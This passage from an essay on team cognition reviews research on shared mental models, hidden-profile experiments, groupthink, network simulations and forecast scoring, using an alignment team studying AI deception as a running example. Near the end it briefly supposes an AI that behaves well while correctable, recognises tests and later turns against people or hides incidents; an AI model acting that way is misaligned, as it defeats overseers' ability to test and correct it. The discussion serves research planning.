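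Team cognition adds predictive value beyond cohesion and process, which also suggests that knowledge matters in addition to interaction. In the 2017 update, cognition had a standardized weight of 0.25, compared with 0.16 for cohesion and 0.10 for process. If cognition were only another name for interaction, the measures of process should have accounted for more of its effect. Supporters of the interactive theory could answer that most of those measures are summary ratings, which miss much of the moment-to-moment interaction between members.

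Supporters of shared mental models also reply that interaction itself needs some common ground. News of a blocked bridge helps only if the vehicle planner understands that it rules out the current route. Transactive memory also depends on common ground, since members must agree on who is responsible for what. Kozlowski and Ilgen's view that process and structure shape each other is compatible with both positions, because people who work together develop common knowledge and use it when they next work together.

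The disagreement still matters in practice. A research leader who wants a team to understand AI risk the same way might assign a reading list and test whether members' answers converge. A leader persuaded by Cooke and colleagues would instead have the team run a small experiment together and observe how members handled an unexpected result.

### Sharing only where the work connects

Lim (2022), in *Shared mental models and task decomposition*, argues that when a team can divide its task into parts, not every member needs a similar model. The overlap each pair of members needs depends on factors such as the task's complexity, how separable its parts are and how work flows between them. Unnecessary overlap can hurt performance by overloading members with information. Lewis and Herndon similarly expect transactive memory to be most useful for tasks that people can divide. Neither paper tests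 its theoretical argument with new data.

A hypothetical group of six researchers shows how much time a team might save. If each person spends an hour a week keeping up with each colleague's work, the group's 15 pairs spend 30 hours in total. If the work instead moves in a chain, with each person passing results only to the next, only five pairs exchange work directly, and they spend ten hours keeping up with each other. The other 20 hours may still produce useful ideas, but the handoffs do not require them.

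This would also explain why a team's average similarity can be a poor guide to its performance. Suppose in one such group the five pairs who exchange work have similarity scores of 0.8 and the other ten pairs have scores of 0.2. In another group, the five pairs who exchange work score 0.2 and the rest score 0.5. Both groups average 0.4, but in the first group the most similar pairs are the ones who exchange work. Lim recommends measuring similarity within the relevant subsets of a team as well as across the whole team.

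The closest existing evidence is mixed. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus compared teams whose members all depended heavily on one another with teams whose members could do much of their work alone. Shared or accurate models were more strongly related to process in the highly interdependent teams (0.34 against 0.21), as Lim's argument would predict, but less strongly related to performance (0.28 against 0.38). The analysis included no teams with low interdependence, and it compared whole teams, so it could not test whether agreement matters most between the members who exchange work.

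The argument also assumes that a team can tell in advance which parts of its work depend on each other. An assembly team usually can, but a researcher studying deception and another studying training rewards may discover that their work is connected only when one person's result makes no sense without the other's.

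## The case that shared models narrow a team's thinking

Lim objects to unnecessary overlap because it overloads members with information. Other researchers see a more serious problem. People who understand a problem in the same way tend to raise the same facts and try the same solutions, so a team can lose much of the benefit of having several members. Most of these researchers did not set out to study shared mental models, and their evidence ranges from laboratory discussions to computer simulations.

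### Discussion favors what everyone already knows

In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus devised the hidden-profile task to test whether groups combine what their members know. Members can identify the best option only if they pool facts that each holds alone.

Suppose three researchers must choose between two experiments, A and B, and every advantage counts equally. All three know the same three advantages of A and the same one advantage of B. Each researcher also knows one more advantage of B that the other two don't know about.

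| | Advantages all three know | Advantages only one member knows | Advantages each member sees | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment A | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Experiment B | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

Each of the three members arrives preferring A, knowing three advantages of A and two of B, although B is better by four advantages to three. The discussion may not correct this, because all three people can bring up a fact they share, but only one can bring up a private fact. If each person has a 50 percent chance of mentioning each fact they know, the group has an 87.5 percent chance of hearing any given shared fact and a 50 percent chance of hearing any given private one. The chance that all three private advantages of B come up is only one in eight, even if nobody is biased or secretive.

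Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 25 years of such experiments in a 2012 meta-analysis. Grote and Kozlowski (2023) report its two main results in *Teamwork doesn't just happen*. Groups mentioned common information two standard deviations more than unique information, and they were eight times less likely to decide correctly than groups whose members all had the full information.

Early agreement makes the problem worse. *Quality of group decisions by board members* attributes part of the failure to group confirmation bias, the tendency to stick with the option that most members preferred before they talked. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite an experiment by Schulz-Hardt, Mayer and Frey in which teams made better decisions when members' initial preferences differed. If one researcher in the example above had initially favored B, the other two would have had a reason to ask why.

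These experiments are strong evidence about how groups handle facts, but weaker evidence about shared mental models, because two people can hold different facts and still understand the task in the same way. Researchers also design hidden profiles so that the common facts mislead, whereas in ordinary work the facts everyone knows often support the right choice. A manager therefore can't use the eightfold difference to estimate how often a real team will go wrong.

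### Agreement looks like evidence

A team may also stop asking questions because its members seem to agree. The psychologist Irving Janis gave the best-known account of this in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972). Groupthink occurs when members of a close-knit group want unanimity so much that they stop appraising alternatives realistically. His main example was the Bay of Pigs, the failed invasion of Cuba that President Kennedy's advisers approved in 1961. Some advisers had doubts but kept quiet in meetings, and the others took their silence for consent.

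Later researchers have questioned the evidence. Aldag and Fuller objected in *Beyond Fiasco* (1993) that most of the support came from case studies by researchers who already knew how the decisions had turned out. Janis compared the fiascos with two successes, but someone who knows a plan failed will easily find signs of bad thinking in the meetings that produced it. Experiments have given the full theory only patchy support.

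Janis's view of close-knit groups also fits poorly with research on ordinary teams. Grote and Kozlowski cite a meta-analysis in which more cohesive groups performed better, with a corrected correlation of 0.46 where members depended heavily on one another and 0.21 where they did not. Janis could reply that cohesion does harm only when combined with other conditions, such as a domineering leader or isolation from outside advice. That reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test.

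Agreement can mislead a group even if nobody feels pressure to conform. Economists call this an information cascade, and Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, illustrates it with a bag of red and blue marbles. Each person privately draws three marbles, listens to everyone who speaks before them, and then announces which color they think is more common. Suppose you are fourth, you draw two blue marbles and one red, and the first three people have all said "red."

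The first person must have drawn at least two reds. Combined with your own draw, that makes either three reds and three blues or four reds and two blues, so you should say "red" too. The second and third people were in the same position and would have said "red" after any draw except three blues, so their announcements reveal little about what they saw.

Suppose the bag is equally likely to be two-thirds red or two-thirds blue, and people return their marbles after each draw. If three people who had not heard each other all said "red," the odds in favor of red would be about 23 to 1. If each had heard the earlier answers, the odds would be only about 5 to 1, so someone who treats the three as independent opinions will be far too confident.

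According to Zollman, experiments largely confirm that groups in this setting fail to use all the information they have, and participants do not realize that they should discount the later announcements. Some participants ignore the others and go by their own draw, which helps everyone who speaks after them. A research group whose members give their opinions in order of seniority has much the same problem, and its junior members' agreement may add very little evidence.

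### A common framing hides solutions

Members may also share a definition of the problem that leaves out the best answer. In a 2007 theoretical paper, Cronin and Weingart use the term "representational gaps" for differences in how members define the team's problem, including what they are trying to achieve and which actions they think are available. These gaps make coordination harder because members misread each other's proposals and may come into conflict. But they can also bring in options that a team with a single definition would not consider.

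The invented researchers A, B and C from the section on measurement have a gap of this kind. A and B connect deception with output monitoring, so they would probably look for better ways to catch an AI system misleading people. C connects it with the training reward and might propose changing that reward. A and B could dismiss this as a different project. But if C had adopted their definition to avoid an argument, nobody would have proposed changing the reward.

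In 2004, Lu Hong and Scott Page built a mathematical model of the benefit of different approaches. In it, each problem solver starts from some solution and improves it as far as their own method allows. In a group, the next member continues from there.

The smallest useful example has four solutions, worth 40, 60, 80 and 100 points, and two methods:

| Starting solution | Where method P stops | Where method Q stops |
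|---|---|---|
| 40 | 80 | 60 |
| 60 | 100 | 60 |
| 80 | 80 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

Averaged over the four starting points, P scores 90 and Q scores 80. Two people who both use P still average 90, because the second gets stuck where the first did. One person using P and one using Q always reach 100. Starting from 40, for instance, P gets to 80, and Q then gets from 80 to 100.

The theorem extends this to large populations of problem solvers. It assumes that no single method always finds the best solution, that some available method can improve on every inferior solution, and that one method is best on average. A large enough random group will almost certainly include every method, so it can keep improving until it reaches the best solution. A group of the same size picked from the top of a very large pool will all use the method that is best on average, because the pool contains so many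 copies of it. The random group does better because that one method sometimes stops at an inferior solution.

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson objected that this result is close to trivial. The assumptions guarantee that the random group can always find an improvement, and the group of "best" solvers is one solver repeated many times, whereas the top candidates for a real job usually differ from each other. The proof must also assume that no two solutions are equally good, since otherwise two members could keep switching between tied solutions and never reach the best one.

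Thompson's criticism is fair. The theorem shows that a mixture of methods can beat copies of the best one, but not that it usually will, let alone that ability is unimportant. Zollman's review gives a more useful rule. Across several kinds of model, variety in how people search helps with hard problems but makes little difference with easy ones, because most people can solve those alone. This variety is in opinions and behavior, which Zollman distinguishes from demographic diversity.

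### Groups settle too early

Members who start with different ideas can lose them too soon. March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, simulated an organization whose members learn from its official beliefs while those beliefs gradually change to match the members who know more. The organization ended up knowing more when members adopted the official beliefs slowly, because fast learners gave up correct but unusual beliefs before anyone else could learn from them.

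The organization learned most when it was quick to learn from members who were slow to conform. A mixture of fast and slow learners also helped. The slow learners contributed most of the new knowledge, and the fast ones gained most from it. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited* extends the simulation and finds that a little staff turnover also reduces the harm done by rapid conformity.

*The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) shows how the same thing can happen to scientists who reason perfectly well. Four medical researchers must choose between an old treatment, whose success rate they know, and a new one, which is better, though they don't know that yet. Each tests whichever treatment they think is better.

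| Researcher | Initial probability that the new treatment is better | Treatment tested | Probability after hearing both results |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | Old | 0.18 |
| B | 0.49 | Old | 0.30 |
| C | 0.51 | New | 0.32 |
| D | 0.66 | New | 0.46 |

C and D both get disappointing results. Each such result has a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse, so even when the treatment is better, both of them will be disappointed 16 percent of the time (0.4 × 0.4).

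To update a belief, a researcher converts the probability into odds and multiplies by 0.4/0.6 for each disappointing result. D starts with odds of 0.66/0.34, or 1.94. Two disappointing results reduce the odds to 0.86, or a probability of 0.46. All four researchers now favor the old treatment. Tests of the old treatment provide no evidence about the new one, so the researchers will never discover their mistake.

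If D had not heard about C's result, D's probability would have fallen only to 0.56 (odds of 1.29). D would have run another test, and one equally strong favorable result would have brought the probability back to 0.66. In this example, the group would have done better if its members had known less about each other's work.

Zollman then simulated larger groups. In some, every researcher saw everyone's results, while in others, arranged as rings, each researcher saw only two neighbors' results. The rings were slower but reached the truth more often. Among all possible networks of six researchers, those with fewer connections tended to be more reliable, because a run of unlucky results misled only part of the group.

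The simulation relies on some strong assumptions:

- Everyone knows how well the old option works, and testing it reveals nothing about the new one.
- The new option has only a few possible success rates, and everyone knows what they are.
- Researchers always test the option they currently think is best.
- Everyone reports honestly and interprets the results in the same way.

Zollman adapted a model by the economists Bala and Goyal, who compare it to African farmers deciding whether to replace a familiar crop with a new seed. The model fits research on AI risk less well, because nobody can list all the possible answers in advance and work on one threat model may inform work on another.

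The result also depends heavily on the simulations' parameters. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated the simulations with different values. Zollman had given the old option a success rate of 0.5 and the new one 0.501. With ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials per round, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the new option's rate was 0.51 and vanished at 0.525.

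Larger groups also gained little from limiting communication. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected network reached the truth 99.12 percent of the time and took an average of 20 rounds. The ring always reached it but took 1,977 rounds, a delay few teams would accept to avoid an error rate of less than 1 percent.

Restricting communication therefore helps mainly when a group is small, has little data and is comparing options that are hard to tell apart. A small alignment team choosing between research directions could well be in that position. However, Rosenstock and colleagues warn that the models are too simple for anyone to say which real communities they describe.

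They also point out better remedies than keeping people uninformed. Some members could continue with a theory that looks less promising, or the group could require more data before it drops a theory. Under either rule, D would have kept testing the new treatment even after seeing C's result. In a related model by Kummerfeld and Zollman, where researchers often try the option they don't favor, fully connected groups do better than rings.

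*Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many such remedies work by keeping several solutions under consideration while the group moves toward consensus. The diversity has to be temporary, though. Wu and O'Connor (2023) note in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* that whatever preserves it can also delay agreement on a theory that works. In Zollman's later simulations, groups that combined limited communication with extreme initial beliefs stayed divided indefinitely.

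### Evidence from management teams

Like research groups, management teams often have to choose a direction before anyone knows which is right. The evidence from management teams is suggestive but thin.

*Understanding the relationship between mental models, conflict and conflict asymmetry*, a survey of 90 student teams on graduate business courses, found less conflict of every kind in teams whose members had more similar team models. Whether this is good depends on what the conflict would have been about. Kellermanns, Floyd and colleagues (2008), in *The contingent effect of constructive confrontation*, argue that similar models usually improve decisions because members understand each other and fight less. But they argue that less similarity is likely to produce better decisions in teams with strong norms of constructive confrontation, where members expect to challenge each other's ideas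 openly. Such teams can use a wider range of views without the usual damage from conflict.

West (2007), in *Collective Cognition*, studied technology start-ups and found that performance was strongly related to two features of the founders' collective thinking about strategy. These were differentiation, which is roughly how far the team distinguishes between strategic ideas, and integration, which is roughly how far it ties them together. According to Blettner (2009), in *Shared Cognitive Structures and Entrepreneurial Opportunity Identification and Exploitation*, the relationship was an inverted U, with the best-performing companies in the middle. West called the study exploratory, so it is too weak a basis for setting an ideal level of agreement.

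Blettner's own study gives a better idea of what useful disagreement might look like. Blettner interviewed the three most influential people at each of nine software companies in Germany and Switzerland three times over two years, and drew causal maps from the 81 interviews. Companies tended to find and pursue more opportunities when their leaders shared main concepts but had different views of what caused what.

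At a company Blettner calls Epsilon-Tech, all three leaders considered adaptiveness central, but each had a different explanation of how to achieve it. The company planned to expand into a much larger market. Beta-Tech's leaders shared more concepts and causal beliefs than those at any other company in the study. They had quite a few promising ideas, but knew the company so well that they kept finding reasons not to act on them.

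Nine companies are too few to settle the matter, especially since Blettner derived the general claims from the same cases that illustrate them. Epsilon-Tech also had the most complex causal map of the nine, so it may have succeeded more because of richer thinking than because of disagreement. Some of Beta-Tech's reasons for caution may also have been good.

*Shared cognition in top management teams* examines two samples of new ventures from the Inc. 500, a list of fast-growing American companies. The group processes through which leaders arrived at a shared strategy mattered more than how far they ended up sharing it. A leader who announces a strategy and gets everyone to repeat it may therefore gain much less than one whose team reaches the same strategy through argument.

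### Sharing a method without sharing a conclusion

Defenders of shared mental models reply that most of this evidence counts against sharing conclusions, not against sharing a vocabulary or way of working. The norm of constructive confrontation is itself a shared understanding, since it works only if everyone knows that challenging ideas is part of the job. Blettner describes earlier research by Fiol, who found that members of new-venture teams came to frame their arguments in a unified way but still interpreted the content differently.

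There is also direct evidence that shared models can help a team use what its members know. Resick and colleagues (2014) studied 68 four-person teams whose members had different functions in a strategic decision-making task. Teams with higher cognitive ability processed information more thoroughly, and team mental models mediated this relationship. Van Ginkel's thesis, *The Use of Distributed Information in Decision Making Groups*, examines the role of shared task representations, which are members' common understanding of what the task requires. In the hidden-profile example, it would help a great deal if all three researchers understood that their first job was to find out what the others knew.

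The formal models support this reply. Zollman's four researchers agree completely on how likely each result is under each hypothesis, and only their conclusions need to stay different for a while. Hong and Page's problem solvers use different methods but all agree on which of two solutions is better. Without that agreement, P could reach 80 and Q could insist on going back to 60.

The reply has a weakness, however, because adopting a shared vocabulary can commit a team to a conclusion. If an alignment team defines deception as false statements in a system's output, its members may believe they have agreed only on a term, but the definition also makes it harder for them to notice a system that misleads people with carefully chosen true statements.

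## When a team agrees on a wrong model

An alignment team that defines deception as making false statements will probably coordinate well, but the coordination will help only if the definition is right.

The views described so far lead to different predictions about a team that agrees on a wrong model. If similar models help because they make colleagues easier to anticipate, they should help somewhat even when they are wrong. If agreement mainly stops people from asking questions, the team should do worse than one whose members are wrong in different ways, because disagreement gives people a reason to recheck their models. To test these predictions, researchers have to measure similarity and accuracy separately in the same teams. Only a few have done so, and their results conflict.

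### Agreement and learning in a business competition

The most direct evidence of harm comes from *When shared cognition leads to closed minds* (Santos, Passos and Uitdewilligen, 2016), which studied 68 teams with 319 members in a national management competition. Each team of workers, students or both ran a simulated company for five weeks against up to seven rivals, aiming to finish with the highest share price. Every week, the team made decisions such as those on marketing, production and finance, then received a report on the results.

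The study covered only one kind of mental model, members' understanding of timing. In the third week, members rated how closely four activities were related, which gave only six pairs to rate: allocating time to each activity, agreeing on how long decisions would take, planning each member's work, and drawing up a weekly plan. The researchers scored similarity by correlating members' ratings, and accuracy by how close the ratings were to the average of those from 12 past winners of the competition. A week later, members filled in a questionnaire about their team's learning behavior, such as discussing errors and exploring different perspectives.

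Santos and colleagues expected both similarity and accuracy to go with more learning. Neither did on its own, but the two interacted, meaning that the link between similarity and learning depended on how accurate the team was. Their regression implies this formula:

Effect of similarity on learning = −0.35 + 2.15 × (team's accuracy − average accuracy)

Among less accurate teams, those with more similar models reported less learning, while among more accurate teams similarity made no clear difference. For a team one standard deviation (0.37) below average accuracy, the effect of similarity on reported learning is −0.35 − 0.80, or −1.15. This is statistically significant (p < 0.01), so a result this large would be very unlikely if there were no true relationship. For a team one standard deviation above average, the effect is −0.35 + 0.80, or 0.45, which is not significant (p = 0.13).

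Among less accurate teams, a team one standard deviation (0.40) higher in similarity than another would score about 0.46 points lower on the seven-point learning scale. That is a substantial difference, about two-thirds of a standard deviation in learning.

Santos and colleagues attribute the result to closed-mindedness, a symptom of groupthink. Members who disagree about the timing have a reason to discuss it, but members who agree may assume they are right and ignore ideas that challenge them.

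This explanation has a gap. As the researchers point out, members don't know whether their own model is accurate. If agreement makes people overconfident, it should reduce learning in accurate teams too. The researchers answer that people who understand the timing of their work know when they have time to stop and talk. But then an inaccurate team may skip the discussion because it wrongly thinks it has no time, and the finding may not extend to other kinds of model, since a team with a mistaken account of AI deception, for example, can still find time to meet.

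Teams that reported less learning did not clearly do worse, either. The correlation between learning and final share price was not significant, and the paper gives it as −0.14 in the text and 0.14 in a table. The researchers did find an indirect link. Teams that reported more learning also reported adapting better (a correlation of 0.67), and teams that reported adapting better had higher share prices (0.31). However, members rated both learning and adaptation themselves, so the 0.67 correlation may partly reflect how much they liked their team.

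The share prices also cast doubt on the reference model. If the past winners understood timing correctly, teams whose models were closer to theirs should have done better, but the correlation between accuracy and share price was −0.05. Santos and colleagues acknowledge that the winners might have won despite having weak models of timing. A low accuracy score in this study may therefore mean little more than that a team's model differed from those of previous winners.

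Similarity may also have a benefit that this study could not detect. *Shared mental models and shared temporal cognitions* (Santos, 2016) reports a companion study of the same competition, in which similar models of the task and its timing helped teams turn learning into better performance. A team that agrees on a wrong model might learn less often but make better use of what it learns.

### Conflicting results from other teams

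Among the Singaporean infantry teams, agreement seemed to help whether or not the shared model was accurate. Three weeks after the soldiers rated their concepts, each team spent a day in the jungle on six tasks, such as laying an ambush and evacuating injured comrades, while assessors scored its efficiency and the quality of its work. Lim and Klein found that performance correlated at 0.29 with the similarity of task models and at 0.42 with their accuracy. For team models, the figures were 0.21 and 0.23. Adding an interaction between similarity and accuracy to the analysis explained no further variance in performance, although they had predicted that similarity would help more in teams with accurate models.

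This is weak evidence that agreeing on a wrong model is harmless. Interactions are hard to detect with 71 teams. Few teams can have had task models that were both unusually similar and unusually inaccurate, because similarity and accuracy had a correlation of 0.57. If both scores follow a bell curve, only about 11 of the 71 teams were above average on similarity and below average on accuracy.

The study also can't show whether accuracy or similarity matters more. On their own, the correlations above give the accuracy of task models a standardized weight of about 0.38 in predicting performance, and similarity about 0.08. After Lim and Klein adjusted for the teams' battalions, the order reversed, with 0.19 for accuracy and 0.32 for similarity. The adjustment is sensible because the battalions had different trainers and assessors. But if one battalion trained its soldiers better, the adjustment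 would also remove some of the real benefit of accurate models.

In *Relationships Among Team Ability Composition, Team Mental Models, and Team Performance*, Edwards, Day and colleagues (2006) studied two-person teams learning a complex task. The accuracy of teammates' mental models predicted team performance better than the similarity between them did.

Other experiments that Lim and Klein review had mixed results on whether accurate models improve performance. Marks, Zaccaro and Mathieu (2000) found that more accurate teams performed better, but Webber and colleagues (2000) found no significant relationship. Mathieu and colleagues (2005) found that the accuracy of members' models predicted neither process nor performance by itself. Teams did best when their models of teamwork were both similar and accurate.

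*Mental Model Metrics and Team Adaptability* (Resick, Murase and colleagues, 2010) reports the result that conflicts most with that of the business competition. In the study, 56 four-person student teams governed a city in the computer game SimCity. Halfway through, an earthquake struck, and the teams had to build power plants, clear damaged land and build hospitals before people left. The researchers timed how quickly each team addressed these needs. They measured accuracy, which they call quality, against a model that three members of the research team had agreed on.

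Teams with more accurate models adapted faster and ended with larger populations. Similarity alone predicted neither outcome, but it interacted with accuracy in predicting how fast teams adapted. The published coefficients imply that a one-standard-deviation increase in similarity went with adapting about 0.6 standard deviations faster among teams one standard deviation below average on accuracy, and about 0.3 standard deviations slower among teams one standard deviation above. Resick and colleagues conclude that teams need either accurate models or similar ones, "but not necessarily both."

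That conclusion is tentative. The interaction did not appear for the city's final population, and it appeared with only one of three measures of the models, the networks built from paired ratings. Members gave those ratings after two rounds of rebuilding, so responding quickly in those rounds could have made their models better or more similar.

Even so, both studies may be right, because they measured different outcomes. A team that agrees may discuss less and act sooner. After an earthquake, when the main repairs are much the same for everyone, acting sooner is valuable even if the team's wider understanding of the city is poor. When the team's main job is to find out what is going on, the harm from discussing less is likely to outweigh the benefit of acting sooner. Neither study tested this explanation directly, but it fits both results better than a general rule that agreement on a wrong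 model is good, or that it is bad.

How closely colleagues monitor each other may matter too. *Interactions of Team Mental Models and Monitoring Behaviors Predict Team Performance* (Burtscher, Kolbe and colleagues, 2011) describes a study of 31 pairs, each made up of an anesthesia resident and a nurse, who were filmed putting a simulated patient under general anesthesia. The similarity and accuracy of the partners' mental models again interacted to predict performance. When the partners' models were not similar, more monitoring went with worse performance. Someone who watches a colleague closely but has a different idea of the procedure may interrupt steps that were correct. In an alignment team, a reviewer with a different threat model might similarly mistake a sensible experiment for a badly designed one, although a reviewer who shares the author's threat model would be less likely to notice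 a mistake in that model.

Differences in ability may also explain part of these results, as they may in the earlier experiments. *Team Composition, Cognition, and Effectiveness* (2010) studied 67 three-person teams in a simulated search-and-capture task and found that teams with higher average cognitive ability had more accurate and more similar models.

On average across studies, accuracy has only a small lead over similarity. The table compares the accuracy results from the 2010 meta-analysis of team cognition with the similarity results given earlier.

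| Relationship with team performance | ρ | 90% confidence interval | 80% credibility interval | Correlations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.34 | 0.26 to 0.42 | 0.21 to 0.47 | 15 |
| Similarity | 0.30 | 0.22 to 0.38 | 0.05 to 0.54 | 28 |
| Accuracy, objective measures | 0.30 | 0.21 to 0.39 | 0.16 to 0.44 | 11 |
| Similarity, objective measures | 0.25 | 0.18 to 0.32 | 0.10 to 0.40 | 20 |

The confidence intervals overlap so much that the difference in averages means little. The credibility intervals are more informative. The link between accuracy and performance seems to be at least modest in most settings, while the link between similarity and performance ranges from almost nothing to strong. This may be because the value of agreement depends on what the team agrees about, but differences in tasks and measures could also explain it. The 2017 update by Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues combines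 accuracy and similarity into a single figure, so it can't be used to compare them.

A manager can be fairly confident that accurate models help a team. Similar models often help too, but the evidence does not justify making members' models more alike without checking what they believe.

### No verified reference model for AI risk

That check is difficult for a team working on AI risk. Every accuracy score above depends on a reference model supplied by people who had seen the task completed. The past winners had finished the business competition, the army captains had years of service, and the researchers who rated the SimCity decisions knew which strategies worked. Nobody has comparable experience of a catastrophe caused by advanced AI, or of preventing one. Experts can describe how they think such a catastrophe would happen, but no one has verified any of their accounts.

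A research group could still use its most respected members as the reference, but the score would measure how closely everyone else agreed with them, not how accurate anyone's model was. Even in the business competition, where the experts had won, being closer to their model was not associated with a higher share price.

Another option is to use several reference models. Resick and colleagues note that a single expert model rules out the possibility that several different models are accurate, and Mathieu and colleagues (2005) compared teams with experts who differed from one another. An alignment team could likewise compare its members' ratings with those of researchers who hold competing threat models. This would show which threat model each member is closest to and whether the team has left one out, but not which one is right.

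Teams can still check parts of a threat model against evidence. For example, they can see whether its predictions come true, using forecasts, experiments and incidents to check different parts of the model.

### Scored forecasts

Members can assign probabilities to events whose outcomes they will soon know, and then score their forecasts. A common method is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores mean more accurate forecasts.

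The three invented researchers from earlier could forecast whether an AI developer will report within a year that changing the training reward made a system less deceptive. A and B, who connect deception with output monitoring, might each say 20 percent, while C, who connects it with the training reward, might say 70 percent. If a developer does report this, A and B each score 0.64 (0.8 squared) and C scores 0.09 (0.3 squared). If not, A and B each score 0.04 and C scores 0.49.

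The same scores show how disagreement can help a team. If the event happens, the three individual scores average 0.457, but the team's average forecast of 36.7 percent scores 0.401. The difference, 0.056, is the variance of the three forecasts. The average forecast always beats the average individual score by the variance, so a team whose members all give the same number gains nothing by pooling their forecasts. The studies above averaged members' individual accuracy, which leaves out this benefit.

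One forecast proves very little, since unlikely events sometimes happen. Scores over many questions can show whether members' probabilities are too extreme and whether one person consistently predicts near-term developments better than another, but they can't show why. Someone may predict developers' announcements well by following the industry closely, without understanding what makes a system deceptive. A team also can't wait for a forecast of catastrophe to resolve before deciding what to work on.

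Someone with a different threat model should write some of the questions. If A and B write them all, they will probably ask about output monitoring, and their scores will barely reflect their understanding of the training reward.

### Predictions about experiments

Experiments can test a threat model's causal claims more directly. Before the team runs one, each member writes down how likely each possible result is under each threat model, so that nobody can adjust their predictions after seeing the data.

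Suppose the team changes a system's training reward and counts its misleading answers. Under C's threat model, there is an 80 percent chance that the number will fall by at least half. Under A and B's, the chance is 20 percent. If the number falls that much, the odds should shift by a factor of four (0.8/0.2) toward C's model, so a team that started at 2 to 1 in favor of A and B's model should end at 2 to 1 in favor of C's. If the result had an 80 percent chance under both models, the experiment could not have helped the team choose between them, however carefully it was run.

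This is a serious limitation for some of the most worrying threat models. In one, a system behaves well while people can still correct it and turns against them once they can't. If the system recognizes that it is being tested, both this model and one in which the system is safe predict good behavior, so good results would hardly change the odds between them. The team might find a different experiment that distinguishes the two, for example by looking for signs of planning inside the system, but it would still be studying today's systems and assuming that more capable ones will work similarly.

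A shared mistake can also determine which experiments a team runs. A and B might spend a year improving their detection of false statements and correctly predict most of their results, but never test whether false statements are the main danger. They would learn more by asking C to propose an experiment whose result C expects them to predict incorrectly.

### Later incidents

Incidents involving deployed systems can reveal problems that nobody thought to forecast or test for. They also occur under real conditions, with users and incentives that are hard to reproduce in a laboratory, but they provide lopsided evidence about threat models.

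A long period without a serious incident is much weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. Suppose one threat model implies a 10 percent chance of a certain kind of serious incident each year, and another implies a 1 percent chance. An incident would favor the first model by 10 to 1, but a year without one would favor the second by only 1.1 to 1 (0.99/0.90). Ten such years would favor it by only about 2.6 to 1, assuming that the risk stays the same and people would notice an incident. Both assumptions are doubtful for AI, since systems keep changing and a deceptive one might hide what it has done.

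People can often disagree about what caused an incident. If a system misleads its users, two members of a team may blame poor monitoring while a third blames the training reward, and each may become more confident in their existing view. A team can reduce this problem by writing down in advance which incidents would count against its threat model, and by having people with different threat models explain a new incident separately before they discuss it. Where their explanations differ, the team may be able to test them by rerunning the system with either the monitoring or the reward changed.

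## Whether shared models help when the problem is new

An alignment team can decide in advance which incidents would count against its threat model and still face one that nobody thought of. Supporters of shared mental models expect them to help most then, because members have no routine to follow and must predict each other's actions from what they know. Skeptics expect them to do harm, because a team whose members all believe in one approach may keep using it after it has stopped working.

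Marks, Zaccaro and Mathieu (2000), in *Performance implications of leader briefings and team-interaction training for team adaptation*, found that mental models predicted performance more strongly in novel environments than in routine ones, which is evidence for the supporters' view. They put 237 undergraduates into 79 three-person tank crews in a simple simulation and varied the crews' teamwork training, the leader briefings they heard, and whether the environment was routine or novel. Both the training and the briefings affected members' mental models, which in turn improved communication and performance.

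A plausible explanation is that crews in a routine battle can get by on habit, so understanding each other well matters less. But good briefings probably made members' models more accurate as well as more similar, and a crew in an unfamiliar battle would benefit from both. The result therefore does not show that similarity alone made the difference.

### Three kinds of novelty

Whether this result applies to an alignment team depends on what is new. Sometimes a team does a familiar task in a new setting, as an alignment team would if it ran its usual test for deception on a new AI system. Sometimes the task itself changes because the old methods no longer achieve the same goal, as would happen if the new system recognized the test. And sometimes the problem is unclear, because members don't know what would count as solving it or which factors matter. The team might not know whether the system's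 behavior is deception, or whether deception is the right danger to study.

The tank crews faced a new setting. They still had to do a tank crew's job, and they knew what winning meant.

### Practice with disruption

People who know a task well can't necessarily do it together in a new way. *Understanding and Modeling Teams As Dynamical Systems* (Gorman, Dunbar and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which two people tied a shoelace together, each using one hand. Every participant had already reached their top speed at tying a shoe alone, but the pairs took 20 attempts to approach that speed. Their hands tended to move in step, and the more they did so, the longer the knot took. The partners presumably had models of the knot that were about as similar and accurate as models can be, but they still had to learn to coordinate.

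Drone crews show a similar pattern. *Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Cooke, 2019) reports that the performance of three-person crews rose over about four 40-minute missions, while members' knowledge changed mainly during the first mission.

Perturbation training gives teams practice at relearning how to coordinate. The trainer disrupts members' usual way of interacting while they are still learning the task. For example, a trainer might cut the link between two members so that they have to pass information through a third.

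Gorman, Cooke and Amazeen's *Training adaptive teams* (2010) compared this method with two others in 26 teams that flew a simulated drone. The other two were cross-training, in which teammates learned each other's roles, and training in a standard procedure. Each team flew nine missions, three of which tested how well it handled novel situations.

Teams with perturbation training significantly outperformed the others in two of the three tests. Cross-trained teams had the highest average in the third, and their shared knowledge of teamwork had grown significantly. The teams that had learned the procedure adapted least. So cross-training seems to have prepared teams for surprises better than drilling a procedure, but not as well as practice with disruption.

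However, only eight or nine teams received each kind of training. With groups that small, a simple comparison of two groups has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference is at least about 1.4 standard deviations, so the result of any single test mission is weak evidence. Perturbation training may also have taught members more about what their colleagues needed, in which case its benefit would partly come from better team models.

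### New colleagues

A change of colleagues also forces people to coordinate differently. In *Team coordination dynamics* (2010), Gorman, Amazeen and Cooke had people fly drone missions in two sessions, with some staying in the same crew for the second session and others joining a new one. The researchers introduced "roadblocks" such as enemy activity or communication glitches (Association for Psychological Science, *Better Teamwork Comes From Facing Challenges*). The mixed crews handled these better than the intact crews, although their members had no long history together.

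This result is not evidence against shared task models. Everyone had already learned the same task, so the members of a mixed crew probably understood a mission in much the same way. They had no established habits with one another, which may have made them more flexible.

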